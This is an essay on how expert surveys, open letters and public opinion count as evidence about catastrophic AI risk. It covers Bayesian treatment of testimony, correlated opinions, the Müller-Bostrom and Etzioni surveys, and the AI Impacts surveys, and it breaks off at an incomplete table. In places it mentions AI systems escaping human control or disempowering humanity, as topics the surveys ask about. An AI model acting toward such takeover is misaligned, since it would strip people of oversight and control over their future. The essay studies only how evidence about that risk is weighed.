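# Expert and public concern as evidence in debates about catastrophic AI risk

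## How other people's opinions count as evidence

Arguments about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of control over the future, often depend on who is worried about it. Nobody can observe a catastrophe that has not happened, so people on both sides cite opinions. These include surveys of AI researchers, open letters, employees' warnings about their own companies, public polls, and the views of prize-winning scientists, some of whom are sceptics.

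Philosophers call a statement testimony when other people use it as evidence that what it says is true. Most of what anyone knows about medicine or foreign countries comes from testimony, so relying on it is normal. The difficulty is knowing whom to believe, and how much. Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts* that Plato had already raised this problem, in a passage where Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

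### The argument from expert opinion

Katja Grace and Nathan Young wrote the argument out in premise form in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), a list from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent disaster. Their version has two premises:

1. The people best placed to judge the size of the risk are AI researchers, expert forecasters, specialists in AI risk, social scientists in relevant fields, and some others.
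2. The median member of these groups frequently gives a substantial probability to extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, with 0.4% to 5% as the example range.

Grace and Young state two premises and leave the conclusion, that AI is an existential risk, to the title of the list. But people use the same premises to support at least three claims of very different strength.

The most modest claim is that the risk deserves study, and it needs little evidence to support it. Even if the experts' probability of 0.4%, or one in 250, is ten times too high, there is still a one in 2,500 chance that everyone dies. A reader who commented under the AI Impacts list defended the argument at about this level, reasoning that experts could have failed to agree that AI is quite risky, so their agreement is some evidence that it is.

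It takes more to show that the risk has a particular probability, say 5%. The people who produced the number need to be well calibrated, meaning that the events they predict happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. The top of the range in the second premise is more than twelve times the bottom. Grace and Young themselves list the objection that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting and that, as far as AI Impacts knows, none has demonstrated it for speculative events more than five years away.

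People also cite expert concern to show that the risk should have priority in policy. That judgment depends on what a given policy would cost, whether it would work, what else the money and political effort could achieve, and how much weight future people deserve. Machine-learning researchers have no special expertise on most of these questions. Another commenter on the list doubted that the researchers had the relevant expertise even on the risk itself, because they know how to engineer systems but have shown little ability to predict how future discoveries will affect the world.

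Much confusion comes from sliding between these claims. An advocate quotes a median of 5% and asks for a moratorium; a sceptic shows that nobody has tested the 5% and concludes that the subject is a waste of time. Neither conclusion follows. (How persuasive people find the argument is a separate matter, and one that researchers have tested by experiment.)

### Authority, consensus and popularity

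An appeal to authority is an argument that a claim is likely true because a particular competent person believes it, such as "A winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, thinks AI may wipe us out." Consensus evidence is the support a claim gets from agreement among many competent people who reached it at least partly independently, as in "Most AI researchers see some chance that AI will wipe us out." An appeal to popularity relies on how many people hold a view, regardless of their competence, as in "Most voters fear that AI will wipe us out."

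When someone cites a single authority, it matters who chose that authority, because there are many thousands of AI researchers and a motivated advocate can find a distinguished one to support almost any position. A consensus is harder to cherry-pick, though it can still be wrong. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the examples of continental drift, which scientists dismissed for decades after a meteorologist proposed it around 1910, and ulcers, which doctors long blamed on lifestyle, genes or stress until the bacterium responsible was discovered in 1982. The article still holds that where experts agree, other people generally have to rely on them, and philosophers have worked out fuller conditions under which a consensus shows knowledge. Popular opinion is most useful as evidence when ordinary people have direct experience of the matter. A crowded restaurant is some evidence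 of good food because the diners have eaten there, but the public has no comparable experience of an AI catastrophe.

Logic textbooks traditionally list appeals to authority as fallacies, on the principle that an argument should be judged on its merits, whoever makes it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* recounts how scholars in that tradition have increasingly accepted that such appeals are sometimes reasonable, and try to distinguish good ones from bad. The philosopher Douglas Walton did so with a set of critical questions. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* applies these questions to an Australian court case and describes them as covering, among other things, the source's expertise, the field of that expertise, the basis of the opinion, and its consistency with the views of others.

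Walton's six questions are sensible, but they don't settle whether a listener should accept a claim when an arguer answers five of them well and leaves the sixth open. There may also be a relevant seventh question. Hahn and Hornikx (2016), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, examine both the argument from expert opinion and the appeal to popular opinion, and propose using probability theory as the basis for the questions. They treat a fallacy as weak evidence instead of a forbidden form, and show that the same form can be weak or strong depending on its content. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a terrible argument, but "This drug is safe, because clinical trials found no side effects" has the same form, and people sensibly rely on it.

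On this account, how strongly a claim counts as evidence depends partly on who makes it. In *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015) built a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, that includes both an expert's expertise and trustworthiness. In two experiments, participants' ratings of how convincing an expert-backed claim was broadly matched the network's predictions. Earlier, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues on topics such as the safety of a drug. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty that had found no side effects, and had read about them in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Students rated the argument stronger when the source was better and when there was more evidence, and having both raised ratings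 by more than the two separate effects combined, as the Bayesian model predicts. These experiments show that people weigh sources in roughly the Bayesian way, but the case that they should do so rests on the mathematics.

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi disagrees, at least about single experts. *The Devil is in the Framework* criticises arguments that move from "expert E says that p" to "p" when the listener has no other reason to accept p. Mizrahi calls all such arguments weak. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, he gives as a reason that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, which leaves the evidential value of their judgement unproven. He excludes reports of what most experts accept, so his criticism does not apply to consensus evidence. The reliability of expert opinion also varies by field. Astronomers presumably have biases too, but their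 eclipse predictions still come true. However, biases that all experts share would also weaken the evidence from a consensus, because they would lead experts to make the same errors.

### Bayes' rule and the five experts

Bayes' rule, the theorem behind this work, is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 2% becomes 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule is then a multiplication:

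posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds the listener gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds the listener should give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When the ratio is 1, even evidence that sounds impressive should not change the listener's odds.

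Suppose a listener thinks there is a 2% chance that a risk is real. An expert raises the alarm with probability 0.6 if the risk is real and 0.2 if it is not, because experts sometimes panic, follow fashion or want attention. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so one alarm moves the odds from 1 to 49 up to 3 to 49, a probability of about 6%. Each further expert who raises the alarm independently multiplies the odds by 3 again, and the probability climbs to 16%, 36%, 62% and, with the fifth expert, 83% (odds of 243 to 49). But if the other four experts merely repeat the first, the listener should stay at 6%, because treating the repeats as separate evidence would be double counting.

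Goldman proves the general point. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio for the pair equals the ratio for X alone, multiplied by a second factor:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is the slavish follower of a guru X, Y agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1 and the second factor is 1. Y's agreement also adds no evidence if Y follows X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth neighbour should not make it more credible to anyone who knows that all four neighbours heard it from the same source.

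Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y had some chance of catching a mistake by X. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may reach the belief independently of X, for instance through a separate experiment. Or Y may start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and find that the reasons survive them. The second way matters for AI risk because many people first met the worry in someone else's writing. A person who learned an argument from someone else can still count as a separate witness, unless they accepted it uncritically.

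Most real cases fall between full independence and mere repetition, and even a modest amount of copying can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose each of the four later experts has a 50% chance of echoing the first and otherwise judges independently. Once the first expert has raised the alarm, each later expert has an 80% chance of doing the same if the risk is real and a 60% chance if it is not. Each later alarm therefore multiplies the odds that the risk is real by about 1.33 instead of 3. Together, the five alarms raise the listener's estimate from 2% to about 16%, compared with 83% if all five experts had judged independently.

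An expert's silence is also evidence. In the example, an expert stays quiet with probability 0.4 if the risk is real and 0.8 if it is not, so each silent expert halves the odds that it is real. Suppose an advocate presents five worried experts but doesn't mention five others, equally competent and equally free to speak, who raised no alarm. A listener who hears only about the first five would put the probability that the risk is real at 83%, but hearing about all ten would lower it to 13%. This is selection bias, a distortion that arises when the people heard from differ from the group they are supposed to represent. Because of it, a list of worried experts is weak evidence unless the listener also knows how many experts could have spoken.

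The 0.2 is the weakest part of the example, because nobody knows how often competent people would raise such an alarm if the danger weren't real. If the true figure were 0.5, each alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and even five fully independent alarms would raise the listener's probability from 2% to just under 5%. Disputes about whether AI researchers exaggerate for publicity, or keep quiet to protect their careers, are in effect about how likely they are to raise an alarm when the danger is real and when it isn't.

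The listener therefore also has to estimate the likelihood ratio. When an expert announces that the evidence for danger is overwhelming, the listener has the announcement but not the evidence, and must ask how likely such an announcement would be in a safe world. Hahn and colleagues show that this limits how far testimony from a partly reliable source can move belief, however strong the evidence the source reports. Suppose a source has a 60% chance of being perfectly reliable and otherwise raises the alarm on a coin toss. It will raise the alarm with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 4. On hearing the alarm, a listener who had put the probability of danger at 2% would raise it to only about 7.5%, even if the source privately holds a proof.

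### Large groups and shared errors

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. It applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every voter has the same probability p of being right, p is greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other, then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (taking odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. With p = 0.6, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

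The result is striking, but people overuse it. If p is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. The theorem can't establish that a group is competent, because it only shows how majority voting amplifies whatever competence or incompetence the group already has. Grace and Young list the objection that nobody has shown skill at forecasting the long-range future of AI, which challenges the assumption that p exceeds one half for such forecasts.

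The 98% also describes majorities in general, before the votes are counted. After the count, the strength of the evidence depends on the margin. Each vote from a voter who is right 60% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and opposing votes cancel. A 51 to 50 split is therefore equivalent to one vote, while a 61 to 40 split is equivalent to 21 votes, which gives a ratio of about 5,000.

What Condorcet's theorem supports depends on the question the experts vote on. A median estimate of 5% means that at least half the group puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% or less. If they were asked whether a catastrophe will happen, most of them would presumably vote no, and the theorem would count as support for the sceptics. The same people might vote yes if asked whether the chance is large enough to worry about. An advocate who invokes the wisdom of crowds therefore has to say which question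 they mean.

Independence is the assumption that fails most badly. AI researchers read the same papers, train in a small number of departments, and watch the same demonstrations. For estimates that someone averages, such as the probabilities in a survey, statisticians have a simple formula for the cost. If n people give estimates whose errors are equally large, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two people's errors, the average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

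n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors in n opinions are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the opinions count as n independent ones. If the errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), as when followers repeat whatever their guru believes, the opinions count as only one. A hundred opinions whose errors correlate at 0.2 count as about five independent ones.

| Number of opinions | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
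|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

As the number of respondents grows, the effective number of independent opinions approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between respondents. At a correlation of 0.2, going from a hundred respondents to a thousand adds almost nothing, and a survey of every AI researcher would still be worth only about five independent opinions. A second survey of a different kind of expert, with different habits and blind spots, could easily add more than surveying ten times as many experts of the same kind.

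The ρ in the formula is the correlation between errors, not the level of agreement. Two good thermometers agree because both track the temperature. Goldman, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, applies the same distinction to testimony by asking whether two people's beliefs remain linked once the truth is held fixed. Measuring that link requires questions with known answers, so that there are errors to compare. There is no set of past AI catastrophes to provide such answers, so nobody knows ρ for this question. Treating a survey of 2,000 researchers as 2,000 independent pieces of evidence assumes that ρ is zero.

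### Choosing between experts

Experts on AI risk disagree, and most people who have to form a view are novices. When the people who disagree are each other's equals, philosophers speak of peer disagreement, and the experts then face a version of the problem themselves. The novice is worse off, because the novice cannot judge the rivals by their answers. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might still use:

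1. the arguments that the experts give, and how they deal with each other's;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. A novice cannot check today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something, and the novice can establish this without learning any astronomy.

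Forecasters have no track record on human extinction. If it happens, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If the century passes safely, the result will come too late to help and will barely distinguish between forecasters. Someone who said 5% gave the safe outcome a probability of 0.95, and someone who said 0.4% gave it 0.996, so the result favours the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.05. A novice can look at how forecasters did on nearer questions, such as how fast AI systems would improve. This is evidence about a person's judgement, but how far it carries over to a different kind of question, decades away, is a guess.

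The lack of track records also weakens credentials as evidence. In Goldman's account, verified track records support trust in a wider group, because people who have proved their expertise train others, certify them, and vouch for colleagues. AI researchers' credentials have this kind of foundation, because the systems the field builds visibly work. But it supports only their skill in building systems, since nobody has ever been awarded a degree or a prize for correctly predicting whether a technology would end civilisation.

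There is plenty of agreement among other experts to draw on, but the points above about copying and correlation apply to it. Goldman adds that even when neither of two experts has influenced the other, a third party has very often influenced both. He would not defer to scientific creationists if they came to outnumber evolutionary biologists, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders.

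Interests are easier for a novice to find out about, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. With AI, interests are difficult to weigh because they favour different conclusions. A company may gain from playing down a danger that would invite regulation, or from advertising that its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, and alarm helps a safety organisation raise money. A bias shared by a whole field is even harder for outsiders to detect. Goldman's example is a research community that habitually exaggerates how much its findings prove, in order to protect its funding.

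A novice can also compare experts' arguments, and may notice in a debate that one expert answers every objection while the other repeatedly leaves them unanswered. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and considers it a fallible sign of expertise that is easily confused with polish. He also distinguishes statements a novice cannot understand from those a novice can understand but not assess. Much of the AI debate consists of the second kind. For example, one premise in the AI Impacts list is that people will build AI systems that autonomously pursue goals. Because any reader can understand this premise, it is easy to overlook that few have the knowledge to judge whether it is true, or whether such systems could be kept under control.

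Other philosophers are more pessimistic than Goldman about whether novices can work out which experts to trust. *Taking responsibility for health in an epistemically polluted environment* considers similar markers of expertise and concludes that it is too optimistic to expect ordinary people to identify genuine experts by them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that a novice has very poor prospects of settling a technical dispute directly, but recommends that novices also give up trying to choose between the experts. This pessimism seems about right for the question of which expert's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe to adopt. It is less warranted for the claim that the risk deserves study, because accepting that claim does not require a novice to choose between the experts.

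### When the argument replaces the expert

A listener can also consider the experts' reasons directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, claimed in 2007 that "argument screens off authority". (*Seq Rerun Argument Screens Off Authority*, a later discussion thread, dates his post to 14 December of that year.) One fact screens off another if, once you know the first, the second tells you nothing more. In Yudkowsky's example, a sprinkler runs for part of the night and wets the pavement. Learning that it is night is evidence that the pavement is slippery, but someone who already knows that the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the pavement from the time of day.

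He puts truth, argument and expert belief into a similar chain. When a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who meet those arguments tend to accept the claim. An expert's belief is thus a sign that good arguments are out there somewhere. A listener who has the arguments in hand no longer needs the sign:

P(claim, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(claim, given the argument)

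This explains why someone who knows only that a famous geologist has made an odd claim about rocks still wants to hear the argument, while someone who has followed the full technical case and checked the references has little reason to ask who wrote it.

The equation holds only if the listener has the complete argument, including everything the expert took into account, and can judge every step. Yudkowsky concedes that in practice neither condition is ever quite met. Better experts are more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a step can require intuitions that take decades of practice to develop. He concludes that authority still carries slight weight, but a strong argument easily overrides it.

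After a reader has examined an argument, an expert's opinion of it adds only slight evidence if the reader is close to the expert's own level. Most readers of arguments about AI should give it more weight. Suppose an argument is as likely to be sound as flawed, and a reader checks it and finds no mistake. This reader would find no mistake in 90% of sound arguments, but also in 60% of flawed ones, because the flaws are subtle. Finding no mistake therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the reader's confidence that the argument is sound to 60%. An expert who endorses 80% of sound arguments and 20% of flawed ones has also examined the argument. The expert's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4 and should raise the reader's confidence to 86%. A rejection should instead lower it to 27%, even though the reader found nothing wrong. The reader could ignore the expert altogether only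 if they never missed a flawed argument. How far examining an argument screens off the expert's opinion therefore depends on how good the reader is at catching errors, and people are poor at judging this about themselves.

One commenter under the AI Impacts list wrote that expert opinion is an argument for people who don't know much about the topic, and a fallacy of authority for everyone else. Another pointed out that the experts themselves were persuaded by something other than expert opinion. The second comment raises the problem of double counting. A reader who is convinced by an argument for AI risk, and then counts the concern of a thousand researchers as more evidence, needs to know why the researchers are concerned. If they have other evidence, their concern is a further reason to worry. If they were convinced by the same argument, their concern bears on whether the reader missed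 a flaw in it, and it would be a mistake to count it again as separate evidence of danger.

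## The 2014–2016 dispute over whether AI researchers were worried

In 2014 and 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the technology billionaires Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly warned that AI could endanger humanity. None of them was an AI researcher, and many critics replied that the people who built AI were not worried. Both sides then argued about what AI researchers thought, and they produced opposite headlines from the views of much the same people.

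### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Most of the numbers came from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey first published in short form in 2014. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both philosophers at Oxford, sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. Two groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise or host, one on the philosophy of AI and one on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. The other two were the members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) replied.

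The questionnaire defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance of existing by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents then assumed that such machines would exist at some point and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average they gave 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", for a total of 31%.

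This figure is easy to misread as the share of experts who expected a bad outcome. It is an average of probabilities, and the same people gave 52% to good outcomes. It also varied a lot between the groups:

| Group | Invited | Replied | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by (median) | Bad or extremely bad (mean) | Existential catastrophe alone (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
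| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

The conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 responses. Most people who travel to a conference on AGI already think AGI is a serious prospect, and they replied at more than twice the rate of the most-cited authors. The overall median date of 2040 matches the AGI group's median, while the other three groups all gave 2048 or later. If all four groups had replied at the same rate, the average chance of a bad outcome would have been 25% instead of 31%. The average for the Greek association and the most-cited authors alone is 20%, including 7% for existential catastrophe. That is still a lot, though it rests on only 55 responses.

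People who think the subject is confused may also be less likely to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To test for this bias, they pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer, and three did. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that these three expected later dates than the others. But three people are too few to show much, and the comparison they report did not cover the question about good and bad outcomes.

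### Rival lists of researchers

Journalists mostly quoted individuals. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) claimed that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The writer had interviewed several people in machine learning and said he chose them for their research and experience, not their known opinions. The technologist Ramez Naam made a similar claim in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (May 2015). He quoted four researchers who were not worried, including Yann LeCun of Facebook and Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu, and none who were.

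Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, answered that month with a list of his own, *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015). He set out to refute the claim that some academics and businesspeople might worry about AI, but real experts in the field never did. He listed only prominent researchers in AI and machine learning who had made several strong statements about extreme risk, a near-term singularity (a runaway acceleration in machine intelligence), or both. The list included Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook; Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; and Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning. It also included Alan Turing, who wrote that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

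The list did refute the claim that "no serious researcher is worried", because one worried serious researcher is enough to disprove it. The claim had been false for decades. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. Among those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

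But neither Alexander's list nor Naam's could show how common such worry was, because each writer had looked for one kind of opinion. Alexander's list also included people who expected powerful AI soon but were not very worried about it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, thought robots would end human domination and welcomed them as humanity's heirs.

Alexander doubted that there were two camps. The sceptics he had read kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic, and he thought the leading advocates of work on AI risk agreed with both points. LeCun, probably the most vocal sceptic, had also said that people should think about the risk and design precautions even if it was very unlikely and very far off. Alexander thought the real disagreement was about when to start preparing, especially whether AI might improve so suddenly that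 it would be too late to start once the problem was visible.

An economist writing at Econlib, an economics site, said that long lists of experts on both sides of an economic question usually mean that nobody knows the answer. The economist found it very worrying that this might also be true of a threat to human existence.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and one of the four researchers Naam had quoted, tried to replace quotations with a poll, described in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019). In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it has recognized for long records of important work. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When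 do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, six expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) expected it in more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) answered never. So 92.5% thought it was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, with a headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

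Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had asked researchers when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it threatened humanity, and had then treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni's article in effect counted one of the best-known worried researchers as unworried. Bostrom, whose book Etzioni was attacking, thought even his own survey's respondents gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could have used the same data for the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

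This seems right, and other evidence supports it. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of research on the risk had already written that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tend to. They wanted the research to begin early because they thought it would take several decades. In a 2017 post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander wrote that past research had found only a modest correlation between expecting AI soon and thinking it very risky.

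The 20 fellows who answered "never" in Etzioni's poll can't have been worried about superintelligence, since they thought it would not exist. The other 60 answers don't show whether the fellows who gave them were worried. A fellow who saw a 20% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still have had to tick "more than 25 years" as the most likely answer, though many people would find a 20% chance alarming.

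Dafoe and Russell were also selective in the numbers they reported. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That is at least 15 of the 29 respondents in that group, and the 15% includes outcomes that are bad but not catastrophic. The same 29 gave good outcomes a 60% probability on average, so it would have been equally accurate to report that leading AI researchers expect human-level AI to benefit humanity.

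In a short response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stood by his view that scientists should use data to assess claims about AI risk, but did not address the objection that his data were about dates.

### The test of symmetry

Concern among AI researchers is now much easier to cite, and advocates often cite it. Anyone who counts it as evidence of danger should be able to say how strongly the experts' lack of concern in 2015 counted as evidence of safety. A commenter under the 2024 AI Impacts list of arguments made this point, writing that five years earlier one could have built a compelling case that experts nearly agreed there was no risk. The commenter concluded that today's arguments from expert opinion can't be much more robust without a specific explanation of why expert beliefs have improved. Likewise, sceptics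 who cited AI researchers as the people who should know in 2015 can't now dismiss them as unqualified.

By Bayes' rule, concern can raise the odds of danger only if unconcern lowers them, but the two effects need not be equally large. Suppose an expert raises the alarm with probability 0.10 if the danger is real and 0.01 if it is not. An alarm multiplies the odds by 10, while the absence of an alarm multiplies them by about 0.91 (0.90/0.99). It would therefore take about 24 independent unworried experts to cancel one worried one. Someone can consistently give more weight to concern now than to unconcern in 2014–2016, but only if they can explain why false alarms are so rare.

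In 2015 there was some reason to think that researchers found it easier to voice reassurance than alarm. LeCun said hype had killed AI four times in five decades. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio complained of "fear-mongering", which the article said might drive away investors and students. Russell reported that senior colleagues who had never voiced concern in public were privately coming to take the issue very seriously. On the other hand, a commenter under Alexander's list suggested that people who believe in powerful AI are more likely to enter the field, just as optimists about life on Mars may be more likely to study it. That would make researchers too ready to believe that superintelligence is possible.

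Experts at the time were also more concerned than the headlines suggested. The most-cited authors gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%, which is above the 0.4% to 5% that AI Impacts now gives as an example range for expert medians. The comparison is rough, because a few very high answers usually pull averages above medians on such questions. But some of the apparent change in expert opinion may reflect changes in which experts spoke up and what journalists asked them.

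One explanation for the remaining change is that most researchers in 2015 had not studied the question. Bengio, who became one of the most prominent worried researchers, supports this in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), writing that he had not paid enough attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. Anyone who gives this explanation must also discount worried researchers who have not studied the question, and that may include many of the people in any survey of the whole field. They also need a way to tell who has studied it without relying on what each person concluded. Study alone did not change Bengio's mind, since he evaluated Russell's 2019 book on the subject before publication and understood its arguments but still believed that AI research was on a good path.

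Bengio changed his mind mostly because of new evidence. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4 he put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. If the evidence has changed, experts could have been reasonable both times. But anyone who argues this has to accept that experts' lack of concern was a good reason to worry less in 2015, and would be again if they stopped worrying, for instance because progress stalled or control proved easy. They also have to explain how the new evidence bears on danger. Dafoe and Russell's point applies here too, because a better chatbot mainly shows that powerful AI may come sooner. This makes a catastrophe more likely if safety work needs decades, but it doesn't show that the work is needed.

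Expert opinion on this question may also have been weak evidence in 2015, and may still be. An answer in *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* calls AI researchers perhaps the best choice of experts but still not a good one, since forecasting is not their job. This view passes the test of symmetry most easily, and it is the most plausible answer when someone uses a survey to put a number on the risk. But people who hold it can't consistently cite the median from a later survey because it supports their position. They also have few other people to consult. Alexander remarked in the comments under his list that anyone who rejects worried AI researchers as biased and worried outsiders as ignorant has ruled out ever trusting anybody. Another commenter answered that both groups could well be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, but then unworried researchers and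 outsiders are no more trustworthy, and their lack of concern is not evidence of safety.

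## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, 2016–2024

The lists and polls of 2014–2016 could not show how common worry was among AI researchers. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts ran a larger survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, and her team repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Claims that "AI researchers" see a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction usually come from these surveys.

### How the survey works

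*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. The team looked for contact details for everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading AI research venues (five conferences and a journal), and wrote to about 20,000 people. They had 2,778 respondents and put the response rate at 15%. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had covered only two of the six venues and had 352 and 738 respondents. In the journal version of the paper (October 2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that researchers from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two.

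The respondents were working researchers, most of them not famous, with a median of five years in their area of AI. All had published peer-reviewed work at a respected venue, and none were chosen for their views on risk.

Each respondent answers only part of the questionnaire, because the team fits in more questions by putting most of them to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. This has caused some confusion, because a reader who sees 655 answers to a question about extinction may conclude that the other 2,000 people refused to answer it. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, published in October 2025, that the others had received different versions. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Random assignment also lets the team test wording, since two random groups should give about the same answers unless the difference in wording affects them.

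### The extinction questions

In 2023 the team asked each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The general version asked how likely the respondent thought it was that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction, or would disempower humanity in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version, new that year, added "within the next 100 years" to the general question.

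The words about disempowerment cover futures in which nobody dies. Respondents might differ on whether to count a world where people live comfortably while AI systems make every important decision. The answers therefore can't show how much of the probability each respondent gave is for futures in which people die.

Nearly all respondents also answered an older question, which asks them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". High-level machine intelligence here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's. The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% in both the 2016 wave, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 2023 wave.

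AI Impacts ran the latest wave in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an account on a Hungarian business site, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580. The general question produced these results:

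| Wave | Respondents to the whole survey | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 16.2% |
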